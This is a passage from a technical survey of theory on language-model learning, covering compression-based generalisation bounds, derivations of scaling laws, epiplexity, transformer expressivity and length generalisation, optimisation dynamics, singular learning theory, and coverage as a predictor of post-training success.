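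For compute-optimal models, the description takes about one bit per weight, which would reduce the penalties in the example above from 1.7 nats to about 0.66. The number of bits per weight also fell as a power of model size, and if this continues, the guaranteed gap goes to zero. Across a hundredfold range of sizes, larger networks needed fewer bits in total to reach a given loss, so the earlier bounds were misleading because their compression was inefficient. The method also gives sensible results when data run out. On 100 million tokens used repeatedly, the bound was lowest after about one pass and then rose, because the description grew faster than the training loss fell.

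### What the bounds leave out

All of these guarantees concern next-token loss on text from the training distribution, usually for a compressed copy of the model. Qiu and colleagues' code describes the student, so the guarantee does not extend to the teacher. The document-level bound covers new documents, but only for models compressed so heavily that they perform poorly. Token-level bounds are available for models that perform well, though they apply only to contexts that appeared in the training data. Lotfi and colleagues suggest combining the independence of documents with the finer count of tokens, which could narrow the gap between the two kinds of bound.

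Testing on held-out text also gives a far more accurate estimate of the loss than any of these bounds. When training makes a single pass over the data, the loss on each batch is computed before the model has trained on that batch, so even the training loss is close to a test loss. The bounds are useful as explanations because they prove that compressibility is enough to keep the gap between training and test loss within a certain size. They do not explain why training finds compressible networks, as Finzi and colleagues acknowledge, or why the training loss becomes low.

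A tighter bound could not settle how a model behaves either, because models with equal loss can behave differently. The slack in the best of these bounds is also hundreds of thousands of times larger than the divergence that broke in-context learning in the earlier construction.

### Power laws in the loss

Measurements describe the training loss much better than theory explains it. In a single pass over the data, the loss of a language model follows the formula

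loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

quite closely. E is the entropy of the text, and the other terms are the costs of having too few weights and too little data. Such formulas are called scaling laws. Finzi and colleagues use a fitted value of 0.37 for b. Ten times as much data then reduces the last term to 43% of its size, and halving it takes 6.5 times as much data. (The exponent of 0.095 mentioned earlier comes from a fit without the constant E, so the two are not comparable.)

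The rule of 20 tokens per weight follows from this formula. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and because a and b are nearly equal, it is best to increase N and D by the same factor when more computation is available. With a hundred times the computation, the model should have ten times the weights and be trained on ten times the data.

The exponents determine how much a developer gains from more data, but for a long time they were only numbers fitted to experiments. Simon and colleagues put scaling laws in the same category as the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which described measurements before anyone could derive them, and they list predicting them among ten open directions for a theory of deep learning. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, state that no earlier theory could predict the exponents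 for a modern language model on natural text. They derive the data exponent from two properties of the text:

1. The statistical dependence between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, in proportion to n^(−β). (This β is not the exponent in Hilberg's law.)
2. With P training tokens, sampling noise in the measured correlations is about 1/√P. Correlations over a distance n are therefore detectable only while n^(−β) exceeds the noise, which gives a horizon n* proportional to P^(1/(2β)).
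3. The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, approaches its limit in proportion to n^(−γ).
4. If a model makes nearly full use of the text within its horizon, its avoidable loss is proportional to (n*)^(−γ), which is P^(−γ/(2β)).

If β were 1, a hundred times as much data would extend the horizon tenfold, and with γ = 0.325 the avoidable loss would fall to 47% of its previous value.

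Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Llama-style networks from scratch on TinyStories, a set of short stories written by language models, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. The predicted slopes matched those of the measured learning curves well, especially for models with long contexts. The theory also predicts that the curves for different context lengths should fall on a single curve after rescaling by powers of n. This is a harder test than matching one slope, and the measured curves did approximately coincide.

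The formula has no adjustable parameters, but it is not entirely independent of training. Nobody can count how often every long context occurs, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of their own trained networks. They obtained 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for WikiText. The value for a given corpus was consistent across three architectures, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. It is also related to Hilberg's law, whose estimated exponent of 0.8 implies a γ of about 0.2, somewhat below both measurements.

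Cagnetta and colleagues expect the main assumption, in step 4, to fail for shallow networks and for methods that count word sequences, because both learn too slowly within the horizon. The statistics of the text therefore determine the exponent only for networks that learn fast enough, and the theory does not derive which networks do. The theory also leaves out the exponent for model size, and the two corpora are far smaller than those used for commercial models.

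### Epiplexity

A scaling law predicts how fast the loss falls, but a model may learn very different amounts from two corpora with the same final loss. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how much structure a learner with limited computation can extract from data. They call this quantity epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity.

Let X be a random dataset and T a limit on running time. Consider all programs P that can calculate the probability of any possible dataset, and generate samples, within time T. Choose the one that minimises

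|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

which is the length of the program plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with it. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of this best program. The second term, at its minimum, is the time-bounded entropy H_T(X), the part of the data that looks random to this learner.

For example, suppose that a program of 1,000 bits encodes a dataset in 10 million bits, and a program of 500,000 bits encodes it in 8 million. The longer program has the smaller total, so the epiplexity is 500,000 bits. If the longer program takes more time than T allows, only the shorter one qualifies, and the epiplexity is 1,000 bits. A third program of 2,000 bits might reproduce the data exactly by simulating their source, using an enormous amount of computation. For a learner with enough time to run it, the epiplexity would be 2,000 bits and none of the data would look random.

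The definition resolves an apparent paradox about computation. Applying a fixed program to data can raise the data's Kolmogorov complexity by at most about the length of the program, so it seems that a computer cannot create information. Yet AlphaZero started from little more than the rules of chess and ended with megabytes of knowledge about how to play. Its weights contain almost no information in the classical sense, because a short program can regenerate them, but that program doesn't help someone who cannot repeat the thousands of hours of computation it requires.

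Finzi and colleagues demonstrated the effect with cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is 0 or 1 and a rule sets its next value from its present value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits can specify one. The researchers applied a rule 48 times to random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
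|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Very high | Low |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Medium | High |

The models learned rule 15 fully almost at once, made no progress on rule 30, and kept learning only from rule 54. In a further experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues gave networks enough computation to work through the intermediate steps. Beyond a certain compute budget, the best network apparently switched to simulating the rule directly, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. Epiplexity therefore depends on the learner's compute budget as well as on the data.

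The proved results are weaker than the experimental ones. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Finzi and colleagues show that the output of a secure random-number generator has almost no epiplexity for any learner limited to polynomial time. They also show that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the size of the data. For a billion bits, this lower bound is only about 30, up to a constant factor, and the proof does not identify any particular dataset that meets it.

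### Estimating epiplexity from training runs

Nobody can search through all programs, so in practice the candidates are neural networks, and program length is the length of a network's compressed description. Requential coding gives an explicit description. The prequential estimate takes less compute and needs only a loss curve. It adds up, over all training tokens, the loss when the token first appeared in training minus the final model's loss on that token. The result is the area between the loss curve and its final level. This area is small for random data, because the curve stays flat, and also for simple data, because the curve drops at once.

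The prequential estimate is a heuristic because it subtracts one upper bound from another. It is typically several times larger than the requential estimate. The two estimates ranked the datasets similarly in these experiments, but Finzi and colleagues do not guarantee that they always will.

If the loss follows the scaling law with b = 0.37, the data term makes this area grow as D^0.63. Going from a billion tokens to a trillion would then give the model about 78 times as much information in total, but only a thirteenth as much per token. The compression bounds depend on bits per token, so they can improve while the total keeps rising.

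With the same limit on computation, web text had the highest epiplexity of three natural datasets, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was random pixel detail. Finzi and colleagues suggest that text's higher epiplexity helps explain why training on text carries over to so many other tasks. The ranking is consistent with that explanation but cannot establish it, because it covers only three datasets and they differ in many other ways.

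A chess experiment is more controlled. One group of models was trained on games written as a list of moves followed by the final position, and another was given the position first and had to predict the moves. The second order is harder and led to a higher loss and a higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, both groups did about equally well at chess puzzles, but the models trained on the harder order were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. In another comparison, a method that favours data on which the loss is falling fastest gave a 1.3-billion-weight language model higher estimated epiplexity and better results on other tasks than ordinary sampling did.

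Finzi and colleagues state that epiplexity does not guarantee generalisation to any specific new task. It measures how much structure a model has extracted, not whether that structure is relevant to the task, as the equal scores on the chess puzzles illustrate. The practical estimates also do not separate methods from facts, so for a network trained on the Santa Fe process, the area under the loss curve would count memorised facts as structure. To predict success on new problems, a theory would also have to identify which parts of the learned program those problems can reuse.

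## What a theory must say about architecture and optimisation

The compression bounds and the derivation of the scaling exponent do not explain why training produces the networks they apply to. That depends on the architecture, which determines what functions the weights can express, and on the optimiser, which selects one of the many solutions that fit the data. Theorists have proved a good deal about architectures. For optimisers, they have exact solutions of very small models and reliable measurements on large ones, with little in between.

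### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers and runs through them once for each token it writes. A longer prompt adds parallel work within each layer but no more layers. Complexity theorists study this kind of computation with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates that turn input bits into an output bit. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of steps that must happen in sequence.

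*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines the two classes of problem that matter here. AC⁰ contains the yes/no problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with input length. TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. AC⁰ circuits cannot compute a majority, so TC⁰ is strictly larger.

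Any yes/no problem that a transformer decides in a single pass is in TC⁰ if, for inputs of length n, the transformer's depth is fixed, its context is at most polynomial in n, and its numbers have on the order of log n bits (*Ceiling of a Task*, 2026). The proof replaces each operation in each layer with a small circuit, and attention's averages over many positions require the majority gates. If the number of bits is instead small and fixed, attention can't spread evenly over a long text, and the transformer is limited to AC⁰.

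Suppose a ball lies under one of five cups, a performer swaps two cups at a time, and we must say where the ball is after n swaps. Following the ball swap by swap takes n sequential steps. Complexity theorists conjecture that no TC⁰ circuit solves this problem. If they are right, no fixed-depth transformer can solve it in one pass for every n. (With four cups, the algebra of the rearrangements allows a shallow shortcut.) *Let Me Think!* (2025) uses another example, deciding whether two nodes of a graph are connected. These limits all rest on conjectures, since nobody has proved even that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time.

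A little extra depth would be enough, because a model can combine two swaps into one rearrangement, two rearrangements into another, and so on. Ten rounds cover 1,024 swaps. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) cites a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can solve both this kind of problem and graph connectivity. A model can also write down the ball's position after each swap, as in a chain of thought.

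The theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so they do not predict the length at which a given model fails. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates an upper limit for actual models on the longest chain of basic operations, each on at most two numbers, between reading the text and producing the next token. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the chain has at most 11,322 + 20 log₂ T operations for a text of T tokens, or 11,662 at the maximum length. A trained model may use a far shorter chain.

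### The RASP-L conjecture

Even if some setting of the weights solves a task at every length, training on short inputs may not find it. Using a larger model does not reliably help. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which models with 50 million to 3 billion weights, trained to add 15-digit numbers, could not add 20-digit ones.

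Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed a rule for predicting which tasks extrapolate. It uses RASP, a programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. A line may apply the same function at every position, or select earlier positions by a comparison and average their values. Loops are not allowed. RASP-L, the "learnable" version, also limits numbers to small integers and permits only simple operations on positions, such as comparing two of them or moving by one. According to the conjecture, a transformer is likely to achieve length generalisation if three conditions hold:

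1. A single transformer can solve the task at all lengths.
2. The solution is a short RASP-L program.
3. The training data are diverse enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

Models trained to copy short strings can copy longer ones in some cases but not in others. If all tokens in the prompt differ, as in "a c d b", a short program can copy it by finding the earlier occurrence of the token just written and outputting the token that followed it. After c, that gives d. The program works at any length, and models trained on strings of up to 40 tokens copied strings of 50 perfectly. If the prompt has only two kinds of token, as in "a b a a b", the program fails, because b follows the first a and another a follows the second. The model has to track its position in the copy and find the matching position in the prompt. This takes arithmetic on positions, which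 RASP-L forbids, and the trained models failed on longer strings.

Zhou and colleagues also used the conjecture to make addition easier. They labelled the digits, so that a model could find matching ones without arithmetic on positions, and reversed the answer, so that each carry depended only on the digits at hand and the last digit written. These changes made the program short. Once the training examples had more than 40 digits, most models added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through the whole number. With the answer in the usual order, the program is much longer, and models failed on such carries until the training data included many more long carries.

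The conjecture is a rule of thumb, and whether a program counts as short depends partly on the programmer's skill. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also argues that a short program may not make a task easy to learn, because a large network with random weights starts out as a chaotic mixture of many computations. The successful experiments on copying and addition are evidence that this does not generally prevent learning, but they do not explain how training gets from the mixture to the program.

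### A version with a proof

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, replaced RASP-L with C-RASP, a language precise enough for proofs. A C-RASP program counts the earlier positions that satisfy a condition, adds and subtracts such counts, and compares them. It can decide whether a string of any length has more a's than b's with two counts and one comparison. No C-RASP program can decide whether the number of a's is even. The language has no operation for taking a remainder, and Huang and colleagues prove that no combination of its other operations can replace one, even if programs may also use periodic and local information about positions.

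Their theorem concerns an idealised learner. For each n, the learner is given the correct output for every input of up to n/2 symbols. From the transformers that fit all these outputs, it picks one that nearly minimises a penalty on the number of layers, the precision, the size of the weights, and any attention between distant positions that depends only on where they are. If a C-RASP program computes the target, then for every n above some N₀, the chosen transformer is correct on every input of up to n symbols. This holds because the penalty stays bounded, so the learner chooses from a finite set of algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, and the learner rejects it once the training inputs are that long.

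For some tasks, Huang and colleagues prove that no such algorithm exists. They divide a long input in half and show that, for any transformer of the permitted kind, a message of C · log N bits about the first N symbols is enough to work out everything the transformer computes in the second half, where C does not depend on N. Copying an arbitrary string of 10,000 bits requires all 10,000, but if C were 100, the message would have only about 1,330. Addition fails for a similar reason.

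The predictions held in experiments with ordinary training. Huang and colleagues took 17 simple formal languages from earlier work, found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that none exists for the other four. They trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. The models generalised to the longer strings for the 13 languages with programs but failed on the other four. One of those four looks trivial. It consists of strings of a, b and e in which the last symbol other than e is b. All 17 languages are in TC⁰, so circuit complexity alone would not have separated the two groups.

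### How long the training inputs must be

The theorem does not give the value of N₀, and Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length from the size of the program, even for programs with only two levels of counting. Their proof turns a system of equations into a C-RASP program that accepts some string exactly when the equations have a solution in whole numbers. For x + y = z, the program accepts strings in which the number of x's plus the number of y's equals the number of z's. A more elaborate pattern of equal blocks encodes multiplication. If we could calculate a length by which any two different programs must disagree, we could find out whether the equations have a solution by comparing the equations' program with one that rejects everything, on all strings up to that length. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can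 do this for all equations.

A better bound is possible if attention also rounds its numbers to a fixed precision, as it does on real hardware. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues show that strings of length exponential in the size of the transformer are then sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. For example, a program might accept only one string, made of 2³⁰ a's. Writing that number down takes 31 bits, but to distinguish this program from one that accepts nothing, a learner needs a string of about a billion symbols.

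These results assume that the learner sees every string up to some length. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, instead allow N random strings of up to K symbols. They imagine a machine that reads a string and checks whether the trained network and the true rule still agree. For fixed-precision transformers without position encodings, this machine never returns to a state it has left. If its longest chain of states has at most C steps, and each new symbol moves it forward with probability at least 1/s, where s is the number of different symbols, then the error on all longer strings is at most

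constant / (N · a),

where a is the probability of at least C successes in K trials with success probability 1/s. Suppose C = 10, s = 2, and 1,000 strings would be enough if every string reached the end of the chain. The formula then requires these amounts of data:

| Maximum length K | a | Strings needed | String length × number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | no guarantee | – |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,024,000 | 10,240,000 |
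| 15 | 0.15 | 6,600 | 99,000 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 1,700 | 34,000 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 1,020 | 31,000 |

Doubling the string length from 10 to 20 cuts the data needed by a factor of 300, and increasing it further makes little difference. In experiments with ordinary training on three families of tasks, longer strings also reduced the number of examples needed, often sharply.

The constant depends on how the learner chooses among the networks that fit the training data. Henry and colleagues compare a learner that may return any such network with "Guess & Check", which draws weights at random until the network fits. Guess & Check favours functions that many settings of the weights produce. The main term in its bound grows with the width of the trained network times the width of the smallest network that computes the target, instead of with the square of the trained network's width. In the experiments,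 harder targets required more and longer strings, but the size of the trained network had little effect. This is closer to the Guess & Check bound, though network size mattered even less than in that bound.

None of this gives usable numbers for a real model. One of the two formulas for C includes the number of distinct values the computer can represent, raised to the power d + 1, where d is the dimension of an attention head. With 16-bit numbers and d = 64, this term is 2¹⁰⁴⁰. The other formula also becomes enormous for a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens.

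### Which features of deployed models the proofs cover

Huang and colleagues' guarantee covers transformers with no position encoding, or with one learned vector for each position. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension to alphabets that grow with the input, for the same encodings and a similar idealised learner. Most current models instead use rotary encodings (RoPE), which rotate the query and key vectors by angles proportional to their positions. In *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026), Jerad, Svete and colleagues find that if all the rotations repeat after some number of positions, the transformer can express exactly the rules of a temporal logic that includes statements such as "this position is a multiple of three". In ordinary RoPE, the rotations never repeat exactly. In experiments, ordinary RoPE acted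 more like a preference for nearby tokens and could hurt tasks that depend on distant ones. These RoPE results concern what the transformers can express, so they do not guarantee length generalisation.

Henry and colleagues extend their bound to local attention, where each head attends only to the last W tokens. With L layers, the required chain length grows by a factor of R = WL + 1, and the chance of moving forward at each step falls from 1/s to 1/s^R, where s is the number of symbols. With two symbols, two layers and a window of one token, the chance falls from 1/2 to 1/8.

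In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks. The TC⁰ limit should also apply to these layers, since the router only has to compare a fixed number of scores, but the length-generalisation theorems do not cover them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used the same automatic method to calculate a maximum chain of 4,096 operations for a mixture-of-experts model that uses 11 billion weights per token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that mixture-of-experts layers probably reduce depth, but the mixture-of-experts model also has 28 layers to Gemma's 48, so the experts account for only part of the difference.

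State-space layers and other recurrent layers pass a summary of fixed size from each token to the next, which suits problems like the five cups. Because the summary is small, they are bad at retrieving details from a long text, which attention does well. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) proves, under standard conjectures, that a model with both kinds of layer can follow a series of updates to a pointer and then look up the value it points to, which neither kind can do alone. Some recurrent layers can also count modulo m, as *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (2026) notes, which lets them recognise every third position without a position encoding. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) accordingly predicts that, in ordinary text, recurrent layers should help most on tokens that depend on an ordered series of updates. Again, the theorems concern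 what the weights can express, and a separate argument would have to show that training finds weights that do so.

### Large steps and curvature

Near a minimum of the loss with curvature S, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by |1 − ηS|. If S is greater than 2/η, the distance grows with every step, so gradient descent cannot converge to that minimum.

The earlier model with two weights, which computes w₁ · w₂ · x, shows the effect. Suppose we train it on the single example x = 1, y = 1 with the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², starting from the weights (10, 0). Very small steps lead to a minimum near (10, 0.1), where the curvature is about 100. With η = 0.03, the curvature limit is 67, so that minimum is unstable. The weights swing back and forth, the loss climbs from 0.5 to about 400, and within ten steps the weights are moving towards a minimum near (2.7, 0.37),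 where the curvature is 7.5. Both minima fit the example and compute the same function, but as before, they would respond differently to fine-tuning.

In large networks, the curvature in the steepest direction typically rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers there while the loss keeps falling unevenly. Researchers call this the edge of stability, and Simon and colleagues count it among the simple empirical laws of deep learning. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen et al., 2025) explains how it happens. When the curvature exceeds 2/η, the weights start to oscillate along the steepest direction. The oscillation adds a term to the average gradient that pushes the curvature down, and the oscillation dies away once the curvature is below 2/η. The smoothed path therefore follows the gradient of the loss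 plus a curvature penalty just strong enough to hold the curvature at 2/η.

Equations of this kind accurately predicted the training paths of real networks, although their derivation is not rigorous and assumes that every step uses the full dataset. Language models train on small batches, whose noise also affects the curvature. The result still establishes that the learning rate is part of the inductive bias, so a theory must explain more than its effect on training speed.

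### Learning rates and width

The best learning rate normally changes with the width of a network, which makes it hard to compare small models with large ones. In a layer of width n, each unit adds up n inputs. The contributions of the random initial weights mostly cancel, but those of the weight updates add up because they share a common direction. With Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η per step. A unit's output therefore changes by roughly η · n, so the same learning rate has about 16 times the effect in a network 16 times as wide.

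The maximal-update parameterisation (μP), by Greg Yang and Edward Hu, corrects for this. For Adam, it divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by the width and adjusts the initial weights and the output layer to match. Each layer's features then change as much as they can without growing out of control as the network gets wider. In 2022 Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned the settings on a model with 40 million weights and used them to train a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the training run, and the model did better than the published GPT-3 model of the same size.

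Yang and Hu prove that under μP, training approaches a definite limit as the width grows, and that features continue to change in this limit. Under some other scalings, a very wide network hardly changes its features and behaves like a much simpler method with fixed ones. The best learning rate also carries over almost unchanged between networks of different sizes, but this finding is mainly experimental and concerns width more than depth or the length of training. For a theory of generalisation, μP makes it reasonable to study the infinite-width limit as a model of large networks.

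### A case that can be solved exactly

Deep linear networks multiply the input by several weight matrices with no other operation in between. They can only compute linear functions, but their training is not linear, and Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved a two-layer case exactly in 2013. Suppose the data contain independent patterns with strengths s, and the weights start small. If a(t) is how much of a pattern the network has learned at time t, very small gradient steps give

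da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Learning starts slowly, accelerates, and stops at a = s. If one pattern has strength 4, another has strength 1, and both start at a = 0.001, the network has learned 99.9% of the strong pattern by time 2 but only 5% of the weak one. A single-layer network can compute the same functions, but its equation is da/dt = s − a, so at any moment it has learned the same fraction of both patterns. Depth combined with gradient descent therefore favours functions with few patterns.

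### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory explains the preference for simple solutions by the volume of weight space where the loss is close to its minimum. Suppose one model has a loss of w² above the minimum and another has w⁴, with w between −1 and 1. To stay within 0.0001 of the minimum, w has to be within 0.01 of zero in the first model and within 0.1 in the second. The second minimum is degenerate, because the loss is flatter around it than any quadratic curve, so the range of nearly optimal values of w is ten times as wide.

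The share of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. For a loss of w², λ is 1/2, and for w⁴ it is 1/4. An ordinary statistical model with d parameters has λ = d/2. Neural networks usually have a smaller value because many changes to the weights leave the function the same. In the two-weight model, moving along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 doesn't change the function, so λ is 1/2 rather than 1.

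Watanabe's theorems describe a Bayesian learner, which gives each setting of the weights a probability that depends on how well it fits n examples. The negative log of the probability of a region of weights is approximately

n · L + λ ln n,

where L is the lowest loss in the region, up to a constant shared by all regions. Suppose solution A has λ = 10 and solution B has λ = 50, but B's loss is lower by 0.01. With 1,000 examples, B gains 10 from its better fit and loses 276 from its larger λ, so the learner almost certainly chooses A. The two balance at about 43,000 examples, and beyond that the learner switches to B. The theory thus predicts sudden changes as data accumulate. It also predicts the expected test loss of the Bayesian average above the minimum, which is about λ/n.

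An actual optimiser follows one path from one starting point instead of sampling from this distribution, so a large region has no influence on it if the path never comes near. The theorems also apply in the limit where n grows while the model stays fixed, whereas a compute-optimal language model is trained on only about 20 tokens per weight. There is some evidence that the theory is still relevant. Hoogland and colleagues (2024) estimated λ near the current weights while small transformers were training, and found that it changed in distinct stages, some of which coincided with new abilities such as in-context learning.

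Guess & Check makes the same idealisation, since drawing random weights until they fit is sampling from a Bayesian posterior. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander and colleagues, 2025) studies Guess & Check in models that multiply several matrices to fill in the missing entries of a table. The method generalises worse as the matrices get wider, but better as their number grows. When the matrices are wide, gradient descent provably generalises better than Guess & Check, so volume cannot fully explain why gradient descent generalises there.

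### Whether training minimises a complexity

If training always chose the simplest function that fits the data, by some measure of complexity, theorists could study that measure and ignore the path training took. Zhou and colleagues suggest the length of the shortest RASP-L program that computes the function, but this is only a guess, and a preference for short programs can select the wrong rule. Curvature cannot be the measure, because two networks that compute the same function can have very different curvatures. The learning coefficient has a related problem, since it depends on both the function and how the architecture represents it.

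Norms, which measure the overall size of the weights or of the learned matrix, explain which solution training finds in simple cases but not in general. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) gives a counterexample. A deep linear network has to complete a two-by-two matrix with 1s on one diagonal and a 0 and a missing entry on the other. Every standard norm is smallest when the missing entry is 0, but from suitable starting points, gradient descent makes that entry grow without limit as the loss approaches zero. This growth brings the matrix closer to rank one. Its singular values are about 100 and 0.01 when that entry is 100, whereas they are equal when it is 0. A preference for low rank, rather than for small norms, therefore explains the result. Nobody has found the corresponding quantity for a transformer.

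Any such measure would also have to depend on the optimiser. Consider a linear classifier with two weights, both starting at zero, trained to output "yes" for (3, 1) and "no" for (−3, −1). Plain gradient descent moves the weights in the ratio 3 to 1. Adam rescales each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient, so it moves both equally. Both solutions fit the data, but on the new input (1, −2) the gradient descent solution gives 3 − 2 = 1, a "yes", and the Adam solution gives 1 − 2 = −1, a "no".

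Theorists have worked out the general rule for which linear classifier an optimiser approaches when the data can be separated perfectly. Gradient descent approaches the one with the widest margin for a given Euclidean length of the weights. Adam does the same for a given size of the largest weight, provided that the small constant in its formula is negligible. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each weight matrix as a whole and gives all the patterns in an update about the same strength. It maximises the margin for a given spectral norm, which is the strength of the matrix's strongest pattern. In the deep linear network with strengths 4 and 1, an idealised Muon would build up both patterns at the same pace and finish the weak one first, whereas gradient descent finishes the strong one first.

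Cohen and colleagues also apply their equations to RMSProp (Adam without momentum), and find that it moves towards regions where it can take larger steps, which makes later training faster. But no comparable theory describes what function a transformer learns when it is trained on text with Adam or Muon. The margin theorems describe what happens if training continues indefinitely on data that the model can fit perfectly. Pre-training usually makes about one pass over text that no model can predict perfectly, so the order in which the model learns patterns may matter more than the solution the optimiser would eventually reach.

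## What a theory must say about post-training

The network with the lowest loss after pre-training is often not the best one after post-training. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites several experiments in which a better next-token predictor did no better on later tasks. Accuracy just before reinforcement learning can also be a poor guide to the final result. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes work by Kang and colleagues in which models that scored higher after imitating written solutions sometimes ended up worse after reinforcement learning. The share of problems that a model solved at least once in many attempts was a much better predictor of its final performance.

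### The coverage profile

Chen and colleagues explain such results by studying best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a verifier or other scoring procedure picks the best. This involves no training and works if at least one answer is good. The model therefore has to give good answers a total probability of roughly 1/N or more, and its average loss matters only insofar as it affects that probability.

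Let π be a distribution that produces good responses, and q the model. The coverage profile is

Cov_N(π‖q) = P( π(y|x) / q(y|x) ≥ N ),

where x is a random prompt and y is a response drawn from π. It is the probability that such a response is at least N times less likely under the model, so smaller values are better. A response with probability 1/10 under π and 1/10,000 under q has a ratio of 1,000. The model misses it at N = 100 but covers it at N = 10,000.

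Good coverage is enough for best-of-N to succeed. If Cov_M is at most 1/2, then best-of-N with 2M · ln(1/ε) samples has an average reward within Cov_M + ε of π's, for rewards between 0 and 1. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, that takes 921 samples. Chen and colleagues also prove a converse, that for every N there is a task on which best-of-N falls short of π's average reward by at least half of Cov_2N. The task rewards exactly those responses that are at least 2N times less likely under the model than under π. If π produces one of them with probability p, the model produces one in a single sample with probability at most p/(2N), so N samples include one with probability at most p/2.

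The KL divergence is the average of ln(π/q) over responses from π, while the coverage profile is the share of responses for which the same quantity is at least ln N. A low average limits this share:

Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e).

Suppose the KL divergence is 5 nats for a whole response, and we want a guarantee that the model misses at most half of the responses. Then ln(N/e) must be 10, so we need about N = 60,000 samples. If doubling the length of the responses doubles the KL divergence, the same guarantee requires over a billion samples. The bound is almost exact for some pairs of distributions, so a better guarantee has to use information about how training chose the model.

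### Why coverage can improve faster than loss

Suppose one response in a thousand is "yes", the rest are "no", and a learner sees 500 examples. There is about a 61% chance that none of them is "yes". The maximum-likelihood model then gives "yes" a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite. But Cov_N is only 0.001 for every N above 1, because the model misses one response in a thousand.

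Chen and colleagues prove that this happens more generally. They consider a learner that returns the model with the highest likelihood on n i.i.d. examples, from a class that contains the true distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out constant factors and a small rounding term,

Cov_N ≤ F / (n · ln N) + (G_N + ln(1/δ)) / n.

Here F and G_N are logarithms of the number of models needed to approximate the whole class. F requires a close match to every log-probability, whereas G_N allows errors proportional to ln N. For a class of a million models, both are at most 13.8, however long the responses are.

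In the proof, a model's log-likelihood on each training example it misses is at least ln N below that of the true distribution. The model with the highest likelihood can't have a lower total log-likelihood than the true distribution, and chance gains on other examples can offset only a limited deficit, so it misses few training examples. A count of misses carries over to new data more easily than an unbounded loss.

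The amount of data needed can still depend on response length. Chen and colleagues also study models that choose each token by a linear formula on fixed features. If there are very many features, the amount of data needed depends on how much the features vary from token to token given the preceding text. They expect most tokens in real text to be nearly predictable, with only a few pivotal ones. If a fixed share of tokens were pivotal, longer responses would require more data.

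The idea was tested on small transformers that had to find a path through a graph. In one experiment, 94% of the graphs had a single valid path, and most of the others required a rule too hard for the model to learn. Across graphs with 8, 16 and 24 intermediate layers of nodes, the KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to path length, but coverage did not get worse.

Another experiment shows how training can lower the loss and damage coverage. Of the graphs used for fine-tuning, 90% followed one rule for choosing the path and 10% followed the opposite rule, and the model could not tell which rule applied. The KL divergence kept falling, while coverage first improved and then deteriorated. A simplified calculation shows why:

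| Probability the model gives to the common rule and the rare rule | KL divergence (nats) | Solved within 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 96.9% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.33 | 94.1% |

At the lower loss, the model's success rate within five attempts on the rare graphs drops from 97% to 41%. For large N, coverage predicted success in the experiment better than the KL divergence did. Chen and colleagues designed these tasks to separate the two measures, so we cannot infer from the results how often the measures disagree in ordinary pre-training.

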